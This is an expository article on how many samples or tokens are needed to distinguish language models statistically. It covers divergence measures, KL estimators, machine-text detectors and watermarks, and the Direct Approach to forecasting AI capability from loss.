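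The difference matters when proving the minimum number of answers a test needs. Keeping both error rates to 1% requires a TV of at least 0.98. Pinsker's inequality then implies at least 95 answers, and the Bretagnolle–Huber bound implies at least 159. The true number is about 530. For error rates of one in a million, the Bretagnolle–Huber minimum rises to 609, but Pinsker's never exceeds 98, however small the permitted errors.

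### A rare difference

Now suppose that P behaves like Q except that, with probability 0.001, it emits one particular string. Q gives this string probability e^(−50), so in practice Q never writes it. The KL divergence is

D(P‖Q) ≈ 0.001 × ln(0.001/e^(−50)) + 0.999 × ln 0.999 ≈ 0.0431 − 0.0010 ≈ 0.042

This divergence, 0.0421, is twice that for the "Yes" question. For 1% errors, Wald's approximation for the sequential test gives 4.503/0.0421, or about 107 draws. But the string appears on average once in 1,000 draws from P, so there is a 90% chance that 107 draws from P won't include it, and the other outputs give almost no help in telling the distributions apart.

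Wald's identity still holds here, but we can't assume that the running total stops near its threshold. Each ordinary draw lowers the total by 0.001 nats, and the string raises it by 43.1. The observer needs only about 4.6 nats to say "P", so the string takes the total far past the threshold. The total at stopping averages 41.7 nats instead of 4.5, and dividing 41.7 by 0.0421 gives the true average of about 990 draws. A test with a fixed number of draws needs about 4,600 to have a 99% chance of seeing the string.

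The squared Hellinger distance gives the right order:

H² ≈ 1 − √0.999 ≈ 0.0005

With this value, the formula ln(1/δ)/H² gives about 9,200 draws for 1% errors, which is twice the true number. The Hellinger distance works because it can also be written as half the sum of (√P(x) − √Q(x))², so an output can contribute at most half the larger of its two probabilities. The string contributes 0.0005 however improbable it is under Q, but its contribution to KL divergence has no limit. If Q gave the string probability e^(−500), the KL divergence would be nearly twelve times as large, but the observer would need the same number of draws. The chi-squared divergence is even more sensitive to the string, and is about 5 × 10¹⁵ in the original example.

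The max-divergence shows how far KL divergence can mislead. If it is L, a standard inequality gives

D(P‖Q) ≤ (2 + L) × 2H²

KL divergence is therefore always at least 2H² and at most (2 + L) times 2H². For the "Yes" question, 2 + L is 2.2, so KL divergence gives roughly the right number of draws. In the rare-difference example, L is 43.1 and KL divergence is 42 times 2H². As Amos notes, a small KL divergence does not limit every probability ratio, so a divergence of 0.042 alone is not enough to tell which case applies.

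Reversing the direction happens to work here, because D(Q‖P) is about 0.001 nats. It fails if each model has its own rare string, with probability 0.001 under that model and e^(−50) under the other. Both directions then give about 0.043 nats, but identifying the model correctly 99% of the time takes about 3,900 draws when the two models are equally likely beforehand.

### Infinite KL divergence, tiny TV

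Daskalakis and colleagues use a simpler example to prove that no finite number of samples is enough to reliably tell identical distributions from ones whose KL divergence exceeds a given level. Q always answers "Yes", while P answers "No" with probability δ and "Yes" otherwise. D(P‖Q) is infinite for any δ above zero, but TV is only δ. If δ is one in a million, an observer needs about 4.6 million answers from P to have a 99% chance of seeing a "No".

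This happens with real models when a sampling setting excludes unlikely tokens. Without the setting, the model can write texts that it never writes with the setting on, so the KL divergence of the unrestricted distribution from the restricted one is infinite. It is infinite even if the setting excludes so little that nobody would notice the difference.

### Sample sizes from the Jensen–Shannon divergence

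The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids infinite values, and in July 2026 it gained explicit sample-size bounds. Richter, Ben-Ari and colleagues (2026), in *Sample complexity bounds for the Jensen-Shannon divergence*, consider two equally likely sources with a divergence of d bits and an acceptable overall error of ε. They show that an observer who adds up the log-likelihood ratios needs at most

ln(1/ε)/(d ln 2)

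draws. In the proof, they show that the Chernoff information is at least H², and that H² is at least d ln 2. The order of this bound was already known from the Hellinger distance, so the new part is the explicit constant.

They also study a majority vote, in which the observer gives a separate verdict on each draw and goes with the more common one. Their bound for this rule is

2 ln(1/ε)/d²

Suppose P and Q differ only in that each ends 1% of its answers with a phrase the other never uses. The divergence is then 0.01 bits. For an overall error of 1%, the first bound gives about 660 answers and the second about 92,000. The likelihood-ratio rule actually needs about 390, and the majority vote needs about 54,000 if the observer flips a fair coin to decide the vote for each answer that contains neither phrase. The majority vote needs more because it gives these random votes the same weight as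 votes based on a phrase, which identify the source with certainty.

The majority-vote bound fails for some pairs of models. Its proof applies the average single-draw error rate to both sources, which is correct only if the two error rates are equal. For the "Yes" question, the best single-draw rule is to say "Q" after a "Yes", which is wrong half the time when the source is P. A majority vote over any odd number of these verdicts is also wrong half the time under P, although the bound puts the overall error at 1% after about 173,000 answers. Majority voting does even worse in the rare-difference example. The single-draw verdict there is wrong on 99.9% of P's outputs, so taking more votes makes a wrong verdict almost certain when P is the source.

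### Estimating KL divergence with logprobs

The exact KL divergence between two language models is a sum over every possible text, so researchers estimate it from samples. They draw texts from P and compute each one's log-likelihood ratio, r = ln(P(x)/Q(x)), which requires the logprobs from both models. Amos compares three common estimators, each of which averages a different function of r:

- K1 is r itself.
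- K2 is r²/2.
- K3 is r + e^(−r) − 1.

K1 is unbiased, meaning its average over many repetitions is the true divergence. But single values of r can be far larger than that average, and many are negative, so a small sample can give a negative estimate, even though KL divergence is never negative. K3 adds a term that averages zero and makes every value non-negative. K2 is also never negative, but it is accurate only when P and Q are close.

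The table shows the average and standard deviation of each estimator for a single draw from P.

| Estimator | "Yes" question (true value 0.0204) | Rare difference (true value 0.0421) |
|---|---|---|
| K1 | 0.0204 ± 0.203 | 0.0421 ± 1.36 |
| K2 | 0.0208 ± 0.004 | 0.93 ± 29 |
| K3 | 0.0204 ± 0.003 | 0.0421 ± 1.33 |

For the "Yes" question, reducing the standard error to a tenth of the true value takes about 9,900 answers with K1 and only two with K3. In the rare-difference example, it takes about 100,000 draws with either. A sample of 1,000 draws has a 37% chance of missing the string, in which case K1 gives −0.001 and K3 gives almost exactly zero.

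K3 can also be much worse than K1. In *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) fine-tuned a version of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to write positive film reviews and estimated its KL divergence from the original. They drew 4,000 texts for each of 512 prompts. With one text per prompt, K1 gave an average of 6.76 with a standard deviation of 0.16, while K3 gave 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. The tuned model rarely wrote negative reviews, but when it did, the original often gave them a far higher probability than the tuned model did. This made e^(−r) very large for a few texts, and Amini and colleagues attribute K3's bias to numerical instability in computing that term.

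K3 has another weakness when P never produces some of Q's outputs, because its extra term no longer averages to zero. If P always produces "Yes" and Q does so 90% of the time, the true divergence is 0.105 nats, but K3 always gives 0.005.

Amini and colleagues propose an estimator that uses more of the information in the logprobs. At each position in a sampled text, it replaces the sampled token's log-likelihood ratio with the exact KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions. The sum of these values is an unbiased estimate that is never negative and has variance no higher than K1's. In the film-review experiment, the standard deviation fell from 0.16 to 0.11, about as much as doubling the number of samples would achieve.

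This method needs the probabilities of every token in the vocabulary at each position, and it can still miss rare differences. If the string in the earlier example were a single token, one calculation would give the exact divergence. If it were fifty tokens long and Q gave each token a probability of about e^(−1), the models would differ noticeably only after several of those tokens, so the observer would still have to wait for a sample from P to begin the string.

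A good estimate of the divergence does not guarantee a good estimate of its gradient, which training uses to adjust a model's parameters. Amos shows that when a developer uses samples from the model being trained to estimate its divergence from a reference model, differentiating K1 directly gives a gradient that averages zero. Differentiating K3 gives the gradient of the reference model's divergence from the trained model instead. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) likewise reports that K3, which practitioners often prefer for its low variance, gives biased gradients.

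When two models are nearly identical, rounding can erase the difference between them. In an example from Amos, two scores differ by 10⁻⁸, and standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds the two log-probabilities to the same number. An estimated divergence of exactly zero therefore does not prove that the models are identical.

### Estimating KL divergence from samples alone

Without logprobs, the observer must also estimate the probabilities. The direct method is to count how often each output appears and put these frequencies into the KL formula. The result is infinite if any output appears among P's samples but not among Q's. With long texts this is almost certain, even when the two models are identical.

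A better estimator cannot fully solve this problem. Han, Jiao and Weissman (2016), in *Minimax Rate-Optimal Estimation of Divergences between Discrete Distributions*, prove that without a limit on the ratio P(x)/Q(x), every estimator has infinite worst-case error at every sample size. This is because lowering an output's probability under Q from one in a trillion to zero hardly affects the samples but can make the divergence infinite.

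If the ratio P/Q is at most u and there are S possible outputs, the best estimator needs at least on the order of S/ln S samples from P and S × u/ln S from Q. For a single token with a vocabulary of 10,000 and a largest ratio of 100, that is about 1,100 samples from P and 110,000 from Q. Estimating from frequency counts, modified to avoid zeros for Q, takes on the order of 10,000 and 1,000,000. Without further assumptions about the models, ten-token texts would require more samples than any observer could collect.

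Estimating the squared Hellinger distance requires only more than the order of S/ln S samples from each model, where S is the number of possible texts, and the ratio of the two models' probabilities can be arbitrarily large. That is still far too many samples for long texts, so practical two-sample tests often use measures that don't require the probability of each text, such as maximum mean discrepancy.

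## How many tokens of text reveal what wrote it?

A long text can supply as much evidence as hundreds of one-word answers, because every token can add some. If two sources differ by an average of 0.01 nats per token and the evidence builds up steadily, about 1,100 tokens are enough to keep the chance of mistaking either source for the other to 1%. In real text, the evidence often builds up unevenly, and nobody can calculate exact probabilities for human writing.

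### Adding up the evidence in a text

The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditioned on the preceding text. The text's log-likelihood ratio is therefore exactly the sum of its tokens' log-likelihood ratios, even though the tokens depend on one another.

Averaging this sum over texts from P gives the KL divergence. For each position, first hold the preceding text fixed and average over the next token. The result is the KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions after that text. Then average over the preceding texts that P writes. This gives the chain rule:

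D(P‖Q) = Σₜ average over P's texts of D(P(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁) ‖ Q(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁))

Suppose answers to the "Yes" question have a second token, either a full stop or an exclamation mark. After "No", the two models give these options the same probabilities. After "Yes", P writes a full stop with probability 0.5 and Q with probability 0.9, which gives a divergence of 0.511 nats. P outputs "Yes" half the time, so the second token adds 0.255 nats to the 0.0204 from the first, for a total of 0.276.

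The per-token KL rate, r, is the limit of the KL divergence between two text distributions, P and Q, divided by text length, as the length grows. Applying r to a single text requires assumptions about its source. A source is stationary if the probability of any given run of tokens is the same at every position in the text. It is ergodic if every pattern appears in one long enough text about as often as it does on average across many texts. If P has both properties and Q's predictions depend on a limited number of preceding tokens, as with a fixed context window, then the log-likelihood ratio of a text from P, divided by its length, also approaches r, so the evidence grows linearly with length.

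In the "Yes" example, the fixed-size test's 530 answers supply 10.8 nats of evidence on average, and the sequential test stops at about 4.5 nats. The same totals apply to text if each token supplies a small, fairly steady amount of evidence.

| Per-token KL rate in nats | Fixed length for 1% errors | Sequential test, average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 108 tokens | 45 tokens |
| 0.01 | 1,080 tokens | 450 tokens |
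| 0.001 | 10,800 tokens | 4,500 tokens |

### When more text does not help

The chain rule holds without either assumption, but linear growth may not. For example, if two models differ only in how they choose the first token of an answer, and the TV for that token is 0.1, the TV between their full answers is also 0.1, however long the answers are.

A source may also make a choice at the start that affects the whole text. Suppose half of P's texts are recipes and half are poems, while half of Q's are recipes, written exactly as P writes them, and half are news reports. A recipe of any length gives no evidence of which source wrote it, so an observer who sees one text can be right at most 75% of the time. The KL divergence still grows with length, because each further line of a poem makes the text less probable under Q relative to P. The per-token rate is positive, but the probability of error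 doesn't approach zero because P is not ergodic.

Human writing is not stationary either. In *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection*, Basani and Chen (2025) compared 200 human essays with 200 by GPT-4 Turbo, using GPT-2 to compute each token's surprisal (minus the logarithm of its probability). Surprisal varied more within the human essays, which Basani and Chen link to shifts of topic and unexpected word choices.

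Even with two stationary models, a few tokens can provide most of the evidence. After "The capital of France is", both models almost always write "Paris", so that token is weak evidence of which one wrote the text. The models can differ much more where several continuations are plausible. If 95 tokens out of 100 supply 0.001 nats of evidence each and the other five supply 0.2 each, those five provide 91% of the evidence. If they are scattered at random, a 20-token excerpt has about a one-in-three chance of containing none of them.

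### The dispute over detecting machine text

In 2023, two groups of researchers drew opposite conclusions about whether anyone could reliably detect machine-written text. Both measured detectors by the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the share of machine texts that a detector flags (its power) against the share of human texts that it flags (its type I error rate) as the threshold varies. The AUROC equals the probability that a random machine text scores higher than a random human one, with ties counting half, so it is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

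Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved that for every detector

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

where the TV is between the human and machine distributions. By the definition of TV, a detector that flags human texts at rate a can flag machine texts at a rate of at most a + TV. Nor can the rate exceed 1. The area under this ceiling is (1 − TV)²/2 + TV(1 − TV) + TV, which simplifies to the bound.

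A total variation distance (TV) of 0.2 between human and machine text limits a detector's AUROC to 0.68, and a TV of 0.5 limits it to 0.875. Plagiarism accusations require a higher TV, because a detector can catch 90% of machine texts while flagging only 1% of human ones only if the TV is at least 0.89.

The paper relies on the assumption that better models imitate human text more closely, because the theorem does not show that TV is small. Some forecasts of AI ability rest on the same idea. The authors trained small neural networks on artificial three-token sequences, for which they could compute TV exactly, and found that larger networks had a smaller TV. For real text, they sorted tokens into five groups and compared sequences of these groups in the output of four sizes of GPT-2 and in a collection of web pages. The estimated TV between these sequences also fell as the models grew. By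 the data processing inequality, this TV is only a lower limit on the TV between texts, so its fall does not prove that the full distributions moved closer together.

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that a detector often has more than one text to work with, such as all the posts from a social media account. For n independent texts, TV approaches 1 roughly as 1 − e^(−nC), where C is the Chernoff information. It does so for any two distributions that are not identical. The paper gives the number of texts needed for an AUROC of A as

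n of the order of ln(1/(1 − A))/TV²

This number is the worst case, although the paper presents it as a requirement. If a TV of 0.01 comes entirely from a phrase that people never use, looking for that phrase achieves an AUROC of 0.99 with 390 texts, whereas the formula gives about 46,000.

They also trained a simple classifier on word frequencies. Its AUROC rose from 73% to 97% when it saw two passages from the same source instead of one. In another experiment, they estimated TV from short word sequences in 500 human and 500 GPT-2 passages. The implied AUROC of the best detector rose from 58% for single words to 97% for six-word sequences. The six-word figure is probably too high, because most six-word sequences appear only once in so small a collection, and two samples from the same source could also look very different.

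Both theorems are correct, and Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, explains why they do not conflict. The bound applies to all the text the detector receives, whether one sentence or a thousand posts. For the "Yes" question, it limits the AUROC to 0.595 after one answer and to 0.9998 after 530 answers, when TV is about 0.98. Sadasivan and colleagues assume that TV for the available text shrinks as models improve, while Chakraborty and colleagues assume that more independent text from the same source is available.

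The second assumption is harder to justify for a single document. Chakraborty and colleagues extend their result to dependent sentences, but they still assume a text consists of independent groups of sentences, such as passages on separate topics. A choice that affects the whole text, as in the example of the recipes and poems, makes those groups dependent. An investigator can get more text from a chatbot by prompting it again, as the survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) notes, but a teacher with one essay cannot.

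Human writing also has no single distribution. Schnell points out that a schoolchild in an exam and a scientist writing in a second language produce very different text, and that a model's output changes with its version and prompt. A general detector has to separate every plausible human distribution from every plausible machine one, so the pair that is hardest to tell apart determines how much text it needs.

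### Tests on single texts

Telling known models apart does not require a definition of human writing. In *Zero-Shot Statistical Tests for LLM-Generated Text Detection using Finite Sample Concentration Inequalities*, Radvand, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2025) compute a text's average surprisal under each candidate model and attribute the text to the model with the lowest average. They prove that both error rates fall exponentially with text length, assuming that the average KL divergence per token stays above a minimum along the text and that every nonzero token probability is at least some fixed minimum. The proof does not require stationarity.

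They suggest that the errors still vanish if the minimum gap shrinks as 1/√N, where N is the number of tokens, but their bound does not support this. For small gaps, the bound's exponent is proportional to N times the square of the gap, which stays constant in this case.

In one experiment, four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters each wrote 300-token continuations of news articles and Wikipedia paragraphs. The test wrongly attributed a text to the model being tested for at most 2% of the time. It missed that model's own texts 0% to 14% of the time, with the highest rate for Llama 3 on news.

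A second test checks whether a given model wrote a text when the alternative author could be anyone. It compares the text's average surprisal with the model's entropy, which is the average surprisal implied by the model's own next-token probabilities. With a type I error of at most 1%, its power ranged from 72% to 100% across three models and three kinds of text. Radvand and colleagues also ran it with a small stand-in model on a benchmark of about six million texts, where the machine texts came from models ranging from GPT-2 to GPT-4. It detected 82.5% of the unaltered machine texts with a type I error of 5%. The test relies on human text being more surprising to the model than the model's own text, so it cannot distinguish the two when they are equally predictable.

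Detectors of this kind work less well on newer models. Kempton, Drobnyi and colleagues (2026) tested Fast-DetectGPT in *Log-Likelihood, Simpson's Paradox, and the Detection of Machine-Generated Text*. Fast-DetectGPT checks whether a text's tokens are more probable than expected under a model. Its AUROC was 0.96 on text from GPT-3.5, 0.79 on GPT-4 and 0.63 on GPT-5.4. The data sets differed, so the figures are not strictly comparable.

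Kempton and colleagues attribute much of the poor performance to averaging token scores across a text. Suppose a text has equal numbers of two kinds of position. In the first kind, machine tokens score one point higher than human tokens on average, and in the second they score one point lower. The average over the text is then the same for both sources, even though every token carries evidence. They compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within groups disappears or reverses when the groups are combined.

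They found such reversals in real text. They sorted tokens into 50 clusters by a small language model's internal state just before each token. In the largest cluster, GPT-5.4's tokens had a higher average log-probability than human ones, −1.18 against −1.78. In another cluster, the human tokens had the higher average, −4.13 against −4.65. Across all tokens, the two averages differed by only 0.17.

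To fix this, they learn how human and machine scores are distributed in each kind of context, convert each token's score into a log-likelihood ratio and add up the ratios. On the first 200 tokens of texts by GPT-5.4, this raised the AUROC from 0.56 to 0.92 for plain surprisal and from 0.63 to 0.85 for a token-level version of Fast-DetectGPT. The best detector reached 0.94. The method improved every detector on every data set, 30 comparisons in all, but it needs about 2,000 training texts from each source, and the gains are smaller on unfamiliar kinds of text.

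The 2023 bound also gives the minimum TV needed to reach a given AUROC. Sampling error aside, an AUROC of 0.94 requires a TV of at least 0.65 between the two sources, while the uncorrected score of 0.63 would have required at least 0.14. The decline of older detectors is therefore poor evidence that machine and human text have become nearly indistinguishable.

### Commercial detectors

Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested the June 2026 versions of three commercial detectors on passages of about 500 words. The human passages were written before 2022 by 99 bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. The machine passages came from Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model wrote some passages from a prompt of a few words and others after seeing five passages by one of the human writers, whose style it had to imitate.

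| Detector | Human passages flagged | Plain AI passages missed | Imitations missed | Scientific imitations missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0 of 495 | 0 of 297 | 30 of 297 | 25 of 99 |
| GPTZero | 0 of 495 | 2 of 297 | 32 of 297 | 24 of 99 |
| Originality.ai | 19 of 495 | 1 of 297 | 53 of 297 | 29 of 99 |

Showing a model five samples changed its output distribution enough to raise the miss rate from almost zero to between 10% and 18%. The same models wrote passages of about the same length with and without the samples, so the prompt caused the increase. Imitated fiction was much easier to catch, with a miss rate of 1% to 5%. Epoch AI did not test paraphrasing or manual editing.

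A detector with low error rates can still be wrong about many of the essays it flags if few essays are machine-written. Schnell considers a class in which 1% of essays come from AI and a detector that catches 95% of them while flagging 5% of human essays. Only 16% of the flagged essays are machine-written. With Originality.ai's rates for plainly prompted text, that share would be about 21%. The two detectors that raised no false alarms would do better, but finding no errors in 495 passages is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of around 0.6%. At that rate, more than a third of the flagged essays would be human-written.

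### Watermarks

A developer can make its model's text easier to identify by adding a watermark, a deliberate statistical change to the model's output distribution. Sadasivan and colleagues describe a common method that Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed in 2023. At each step, a pseudorandom generator uses a secret key and the previous token to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The program then raises the scores of the green tokens, so the model picks them more often. Anyone with the key can reconstruct the lists and count the green tokens.

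Suppose half the vocabulary is green each time. Text by someone who doesn't know the key should contain about 50% green tokens. If G of T tokens are green, the z-score measures the excess in standard deviations:

z = (G − 0.5T)/(0.5√T)

If 70% of the tokens are green, z is 0.4√T, which is 2 after 25 tokens and 4 after 100. Unwatermarked text has at least 70 green tokens out of 100 about one time in 25,000. This figure assumes the tokens' colours are independent, but they aren't when a text repeats itself, because the same pair of tokens always gives the same colour.

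A typical watermarked text has a z-score of 4 at 100 tokens, but individual texts vary. If each token is green with probability 0.7, only about 55% of 100-token texts reach that threshold. Raising that share to 99% requires texts of about 235 tokens.

The strength of the watermark matters more than the length of the text. z reaches 4 after 400 tokens if 60% of them are green, but takes 1,600 tokens if 55% are. The share of green tokens depends on what the model is writing. When only one token is plausible, as in a quotation or a line of code, raising the scores of green tokens barely changes the choice, so the evidence is again concentrated at positions where the model has several plausible tokens.

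### A difference that only the key holder can find

People without the key can also detect the green-list method. After any given token, the same words are always green, so with enough samples an observer could notice that the model uses them too often. Cryptographers have designed "undetectable" watermarks that avoid this.

The basic scheme leaves the probabilities alone and replaces the random numbers that the program uses to draw tokens. A pseudorandom function computes each number from a secret key and the preceding text. To anyone without the key, the numbers look random, so the text looks like ordinary output. The key holder can recompute the numbers and check whether the text matches them. A practical scheme must avoid feeding the function the same input twice, or the same prompt would always produce the same answer.

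In a simplified case, a model would choose each of a text's 1,000 tokens by a fair coin flip. An observer with the watermark key can predict every token, and the chance that an unrelated text matches them all is 2^(−1000). A 128-bit key allows at most 2^128 watermarked texts out of 2^1000 possible texts, so the TV between watermarked and ordinary output is almost exactly 1, and the KL divergence is at least 872 × ln 2, or about 604 nats.

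By these measures, one text is enough even for an observer who doesn't know the key. But the obvious test, trying every key, would take about ten trillion years at a billion billion keys per second. If the pseudorandom function is secure, no other test is much faster.

Two distributions P and Q are computationally indistinguishable if no efficient test can tell them apart with more than a negligible advantage. The advantage is the difference between the probabilities that the test outputs "Q" under Q and under P. "Efficient" usually means that the running time grows no faster than some power of the key length, and "negligible" means that the advantage shrinks faster than one over any power of the key length. TV is the advantage of the best test with unlimited computing time. A sample size derived from TV, Hellinger distance or KL divergence is therefore enough data in principle, but the test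 may be infeasible to run.

### What next-token training guarantees

The same distinction applies to models without watermarks. Developers first train a language model by minimising its next-token loss, its average surprisal on the training texts. In *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, Cao and Vempala (2025) ask whether a limited observer, called a distinguisher, could tell such a model's continuations from the originals. The distinguisher sees the start of a training document and the next k tokens, and gives a yes-or-no verdict.

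A small KL divergence limits every such observer. By Pinsker's inequality, the advantage averaged over positions is at most √(kr/2), where r is the average KL divergence per token of the training distribution from the model. If r is 0.001 nats and k is 20, the advantage is at most 0.1.

The main theorem concerns recurrent neural networks, which read a text one token at a time and carry a memory forward, and it does not require the KL divergence to be small. For any chosen ε, minimising the loss produces a network whose k-token continuations no recurrent distinguisher of limited size and running time can detect with an advantage above ε. If the distinguisher's size is at most ℓ, the model's size is on the order of k²(ℓ + k)/ε⁴ for a fixed vocabulary, regardless of document length.

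The proof shows how to turn any successful distinguisher into a better model. If a distinguisher has advantage α, reducing the probability of the continuations it attributes to the model lowers the loss by at least α²/(4k) nats per token. The developer therefore trains one network and then a slightly larger one. If the loss falls by less than ε²/(4k), no distinguisher within the limits had an advantage above ε over the first network, because the larger network could have used it to lower the loss further. For k = 20 and ε = 0.1, the threshold is 0.000125 nats. The loss can fall by that much only a limited number of times, so a random starting size from a large enough range works with at least 90% probability, usually without a third network.

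The guarantee assumes that training finds the lowest possible loss for each size, which ordinary training methods do not ensure. The bound on the model's running time also grows exponentially with k, so the theorem does not conflict with another example in the paper, a text that gives a very large number and then its prime factors. Checking the factors takes one multiplication, but there is no known efficient method for finding them. A model that runs in a practical amount of time would fail on such texts, and a small distinguisher would detect the failure.

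The theorem also covers only next-token training, but chatbots are then trained further to follow instructions. Kempton and colleagues attribute much of chatbots' detectability to this further training, which makes models give likely tokens too much probability. They report that three well-known detectors had AUROCs well below 0.5 on text generated with unrestricted sampling by models without this training. This is worse than guessing, but reversing the detectors' classifications would have made them better than guessing, so even these texts differed measurably from human ones.

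## Does writing that passes for human show human-level ability?

Writing that passes for human is good evidence of ability only if the judge would notice the mistakes that matter. A model can also be highly capable without writing like a human. Both points limit what can be concluded from the Direct Approach, which researchers at Epoch AI published in 2023 as a way to forecast advanced AI. It uses a model's loss to calculate how much text a judge would need to tell the model from a human, and treats a large enough amount as a sign of human-level ability.

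### How the method turns loss into tokens

Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, begin with the fact that a model's average loss on human text, also called its cross-entropy, has two parts:

loss per token = entropy of human text + D(human‖model)

The entropy is the surprisal that would remain if the model's probabilities were exactly right. D(human‖model), the per-token KL rate of human text from the model, is also called the reducible loss because better training can lower it.

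A scaling law then predicts the loss from the size of the model and the amount of training data. Barnett and Besiroglu use one that Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted to more than 400 training runs in 2022:

L = E + A/N^α + B/T^β

N is the number of parameters, T is the number of training tokens, and the other letters on the right are fitted constants. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, so the method treats E as the entropy of human text. The other two terms are the reducible loss. Training takes about 6NT arithmetic operations, so the law gives the lowest loss achievable with a given amount of computation.

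Wald's sequential test converts the reducible loss into the number of tokens an ideal judge needs. The judge adds up the log-likelihood ratio of each token and, to be 90% sure, stops when the total reaches ±ln 9, or ±2.197 nats. The total at stopping averages 1.758 nats, so the judge needs about 1.758 divided by the reducible loss in nats per token.

Human judges don't know the exact probabilities, so Barnett and Besiroglu multiply this number by a "slowdown" factor. The result is the model's k-performance, the average number of tokens a given judge needs to reliably tell the model from a human expert. In their chess example, a grandmaster needs 250 moves to identify a model. Most games end sooner, so the model probably plays at about grandmaster level or better.

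That conclusion assumes that a model is competent if its writing can't be told apart from that of human experts. The reasoning is that a judge could identify the model by any mistakes that experts don't make. Barnett and Besiroglu do not claim the converse, that a competent model must be indistinguishable from humans, and point out that a program can be very good at Go without playing like a human.

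### A worked example

The scaling law is named after Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters that DeepMind trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. With DeepMind's published constants, Chinchilla's reducible loss is about 0.25 nats per token. An ideal judge therefore needs about seven tokens to tell Chinchilla's text from human text, and a judge 50 times slower needs about 350.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, later refitted the law to 240 data points they reconstructed from one of DeepMind's charts. They found that DeepMind's fitting program had stopped too early and that rounding the constants had made the predictions worse. The table compares the two fits for a judge who wants to be 90% sure. The last row uses 5,600 tokens, Epoch AI's estimate of the length of a typical scientific paper.

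| | Original fit | Refit |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of human text, nats per token | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Chinchilla's reducible loss | 0.25 | 0.157 |
| Chinchilla's total loss | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Tokens for an ideal judge | 7 | 11 |
| Tokens for a judge 50 times slower | 350 | 560 |
| Extra computing power to halve the reducible loss | 91 times | 49 times |
| Operations needed to pass for 5,600 tokens with the slower judge | 3 × 10³¹ | 2 × 10²⁹ |

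The two fits differ by only 2% on Chinchilla's total loss, the quantity that anyone can measure. But they divide that loss differently between entropy and reducible loss, which changes the estimated computing power needed for a paper-length text by a factor of more than 100. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) supports DeepMind's advice on balancing model size and data, but that advice could be right even if the entropy estimate were wrong.

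Barnett and Besiroglu are much less certain about the judge and the required length. They averaged estimates from Epoch staff, which gave 15th and 85th percentiles of about 10 and 289 for how many times slower the judge is than an ideal one, and about 3,100 and 142,000 tokens for the length. If a text has to pass for only 3,100 tokens with a judge 289 times slower than ideal, the reducible loss can be as high as 0.16 nats. By the refit, Chinchilla already met that standard in 2022. If the text has to pass for 142,000 tokens with a judge 10 times slower than ideal, the loss can be at most about 0.0001 nats.

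If the two estimates are independent, the 80% range for the computing power needed spans about 18 orders of magnitude under the original scaling law. Barnett and Besiroglu had criticised Ajeya Cotra's earlier forecast, based on comparisons with the human brain, for spanning more than 20 orders of magnitude.

### How slow are human judges?

Barnett and Besiroglu describe two kinds of slow judge. One sees all the evidence but divides every log-likelihood ratio by the slowdown factor. The other notices only a fraction of the tokens but weighs those correctly. Both make the same average update per token, so they treat the two as interchangeable.

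The two judges don't stop at the same time. With a slowdown of 50, a judge who underweights the evidence feels 90% sure only when the true total reaches 50 × 2.197, or about 110 nats. For Chinchilla that takes about 440 tokens, by which point the verdict is almost certainly right. A judge who notices one token in 50 needs about 350 tokens and is wrong 10% of the time.

Sempere, in *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, objects that judges who are slower than an ideal judge by a constant factor could notice their slowness and correct for it. He suggests that real people also make errors, sometimes treating evidence that a human wrote the text as evidence that a machine did. A constant slowdown can't represent these errors, because a slowed judge always updates in the same direction as the ideal judge.

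The paper proposes measuring the slowdown with volunteers who reveal a text word by word and stop when they are 90% sure of its source. *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* (Liu, 2024) instead makes a rough estimate from an online game. After two-minute chats, players correctly judged whether their partner was a human or a bot 60% to 70% of the time. Liu estimated that each side had written 30 to 50 tokens, so players had gained about 0.01 to 0.03 nats per token. The scaling law gives 0.14 nats per token for GPT-4, which implies a slowdown by a factor of 5 to 14.

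This estimate assumes that the bots' text was as close to human text as the scaling law predicts for GPT-4. The game used several models, whose developers had not published loss curves. If the bots were easier to tell from humans than Liu assumed, the players were slower than he calculated.

### Low loss does not prevent obvious mistakes

Loss measures D(human‖model), the rate at which human-written text provides evidence that a human rather than the model wrote it. Text written by the model provides evidence of its source at the rate D(model‖human), which the loss does not determine. Liu gives both formulas and assumes that the two rates are about equal once the model is close enough to human.

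For an ideal judge, the difference in direction matters little. By Pinsker's inequality, no judge can be right 90% of the time on a text of fixed length unless D(human‖model) for the whole text is at least 1.28 nats. At 0.25 nats per token, that takes more than five tokens, whichever source is writing. The low loss therefore guarantees that very short texts are hard to classify.

At the lengths a slow judge would read, Pinsker's inequality no longer limits how well the judge can tell model text from human text. After 350 tokens of human text, the total divergence is about 88 nats, and an ideal judge could be almost certain of the source. Whether a person notices the differences depends on what they look like, which the average loss doesn't measure.

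Suppose a model writes exactly like a human, except that at each token it has a 1% chance of lapsing into gibberish. This adds 0.01 nats per token to its loss on human text. The Direct Approach would predict that a judge with a slowdown of 50 needs about 8,700 tokens to tell the model from a human. But the gibberish would start after about 100 tokens on average, and anyone would notice it. Sempere similarly objects to the assumption that the evidence stops close to the judge's threshold, because it fails if a model is nearly perfect but occasionally makes an obvious slip.

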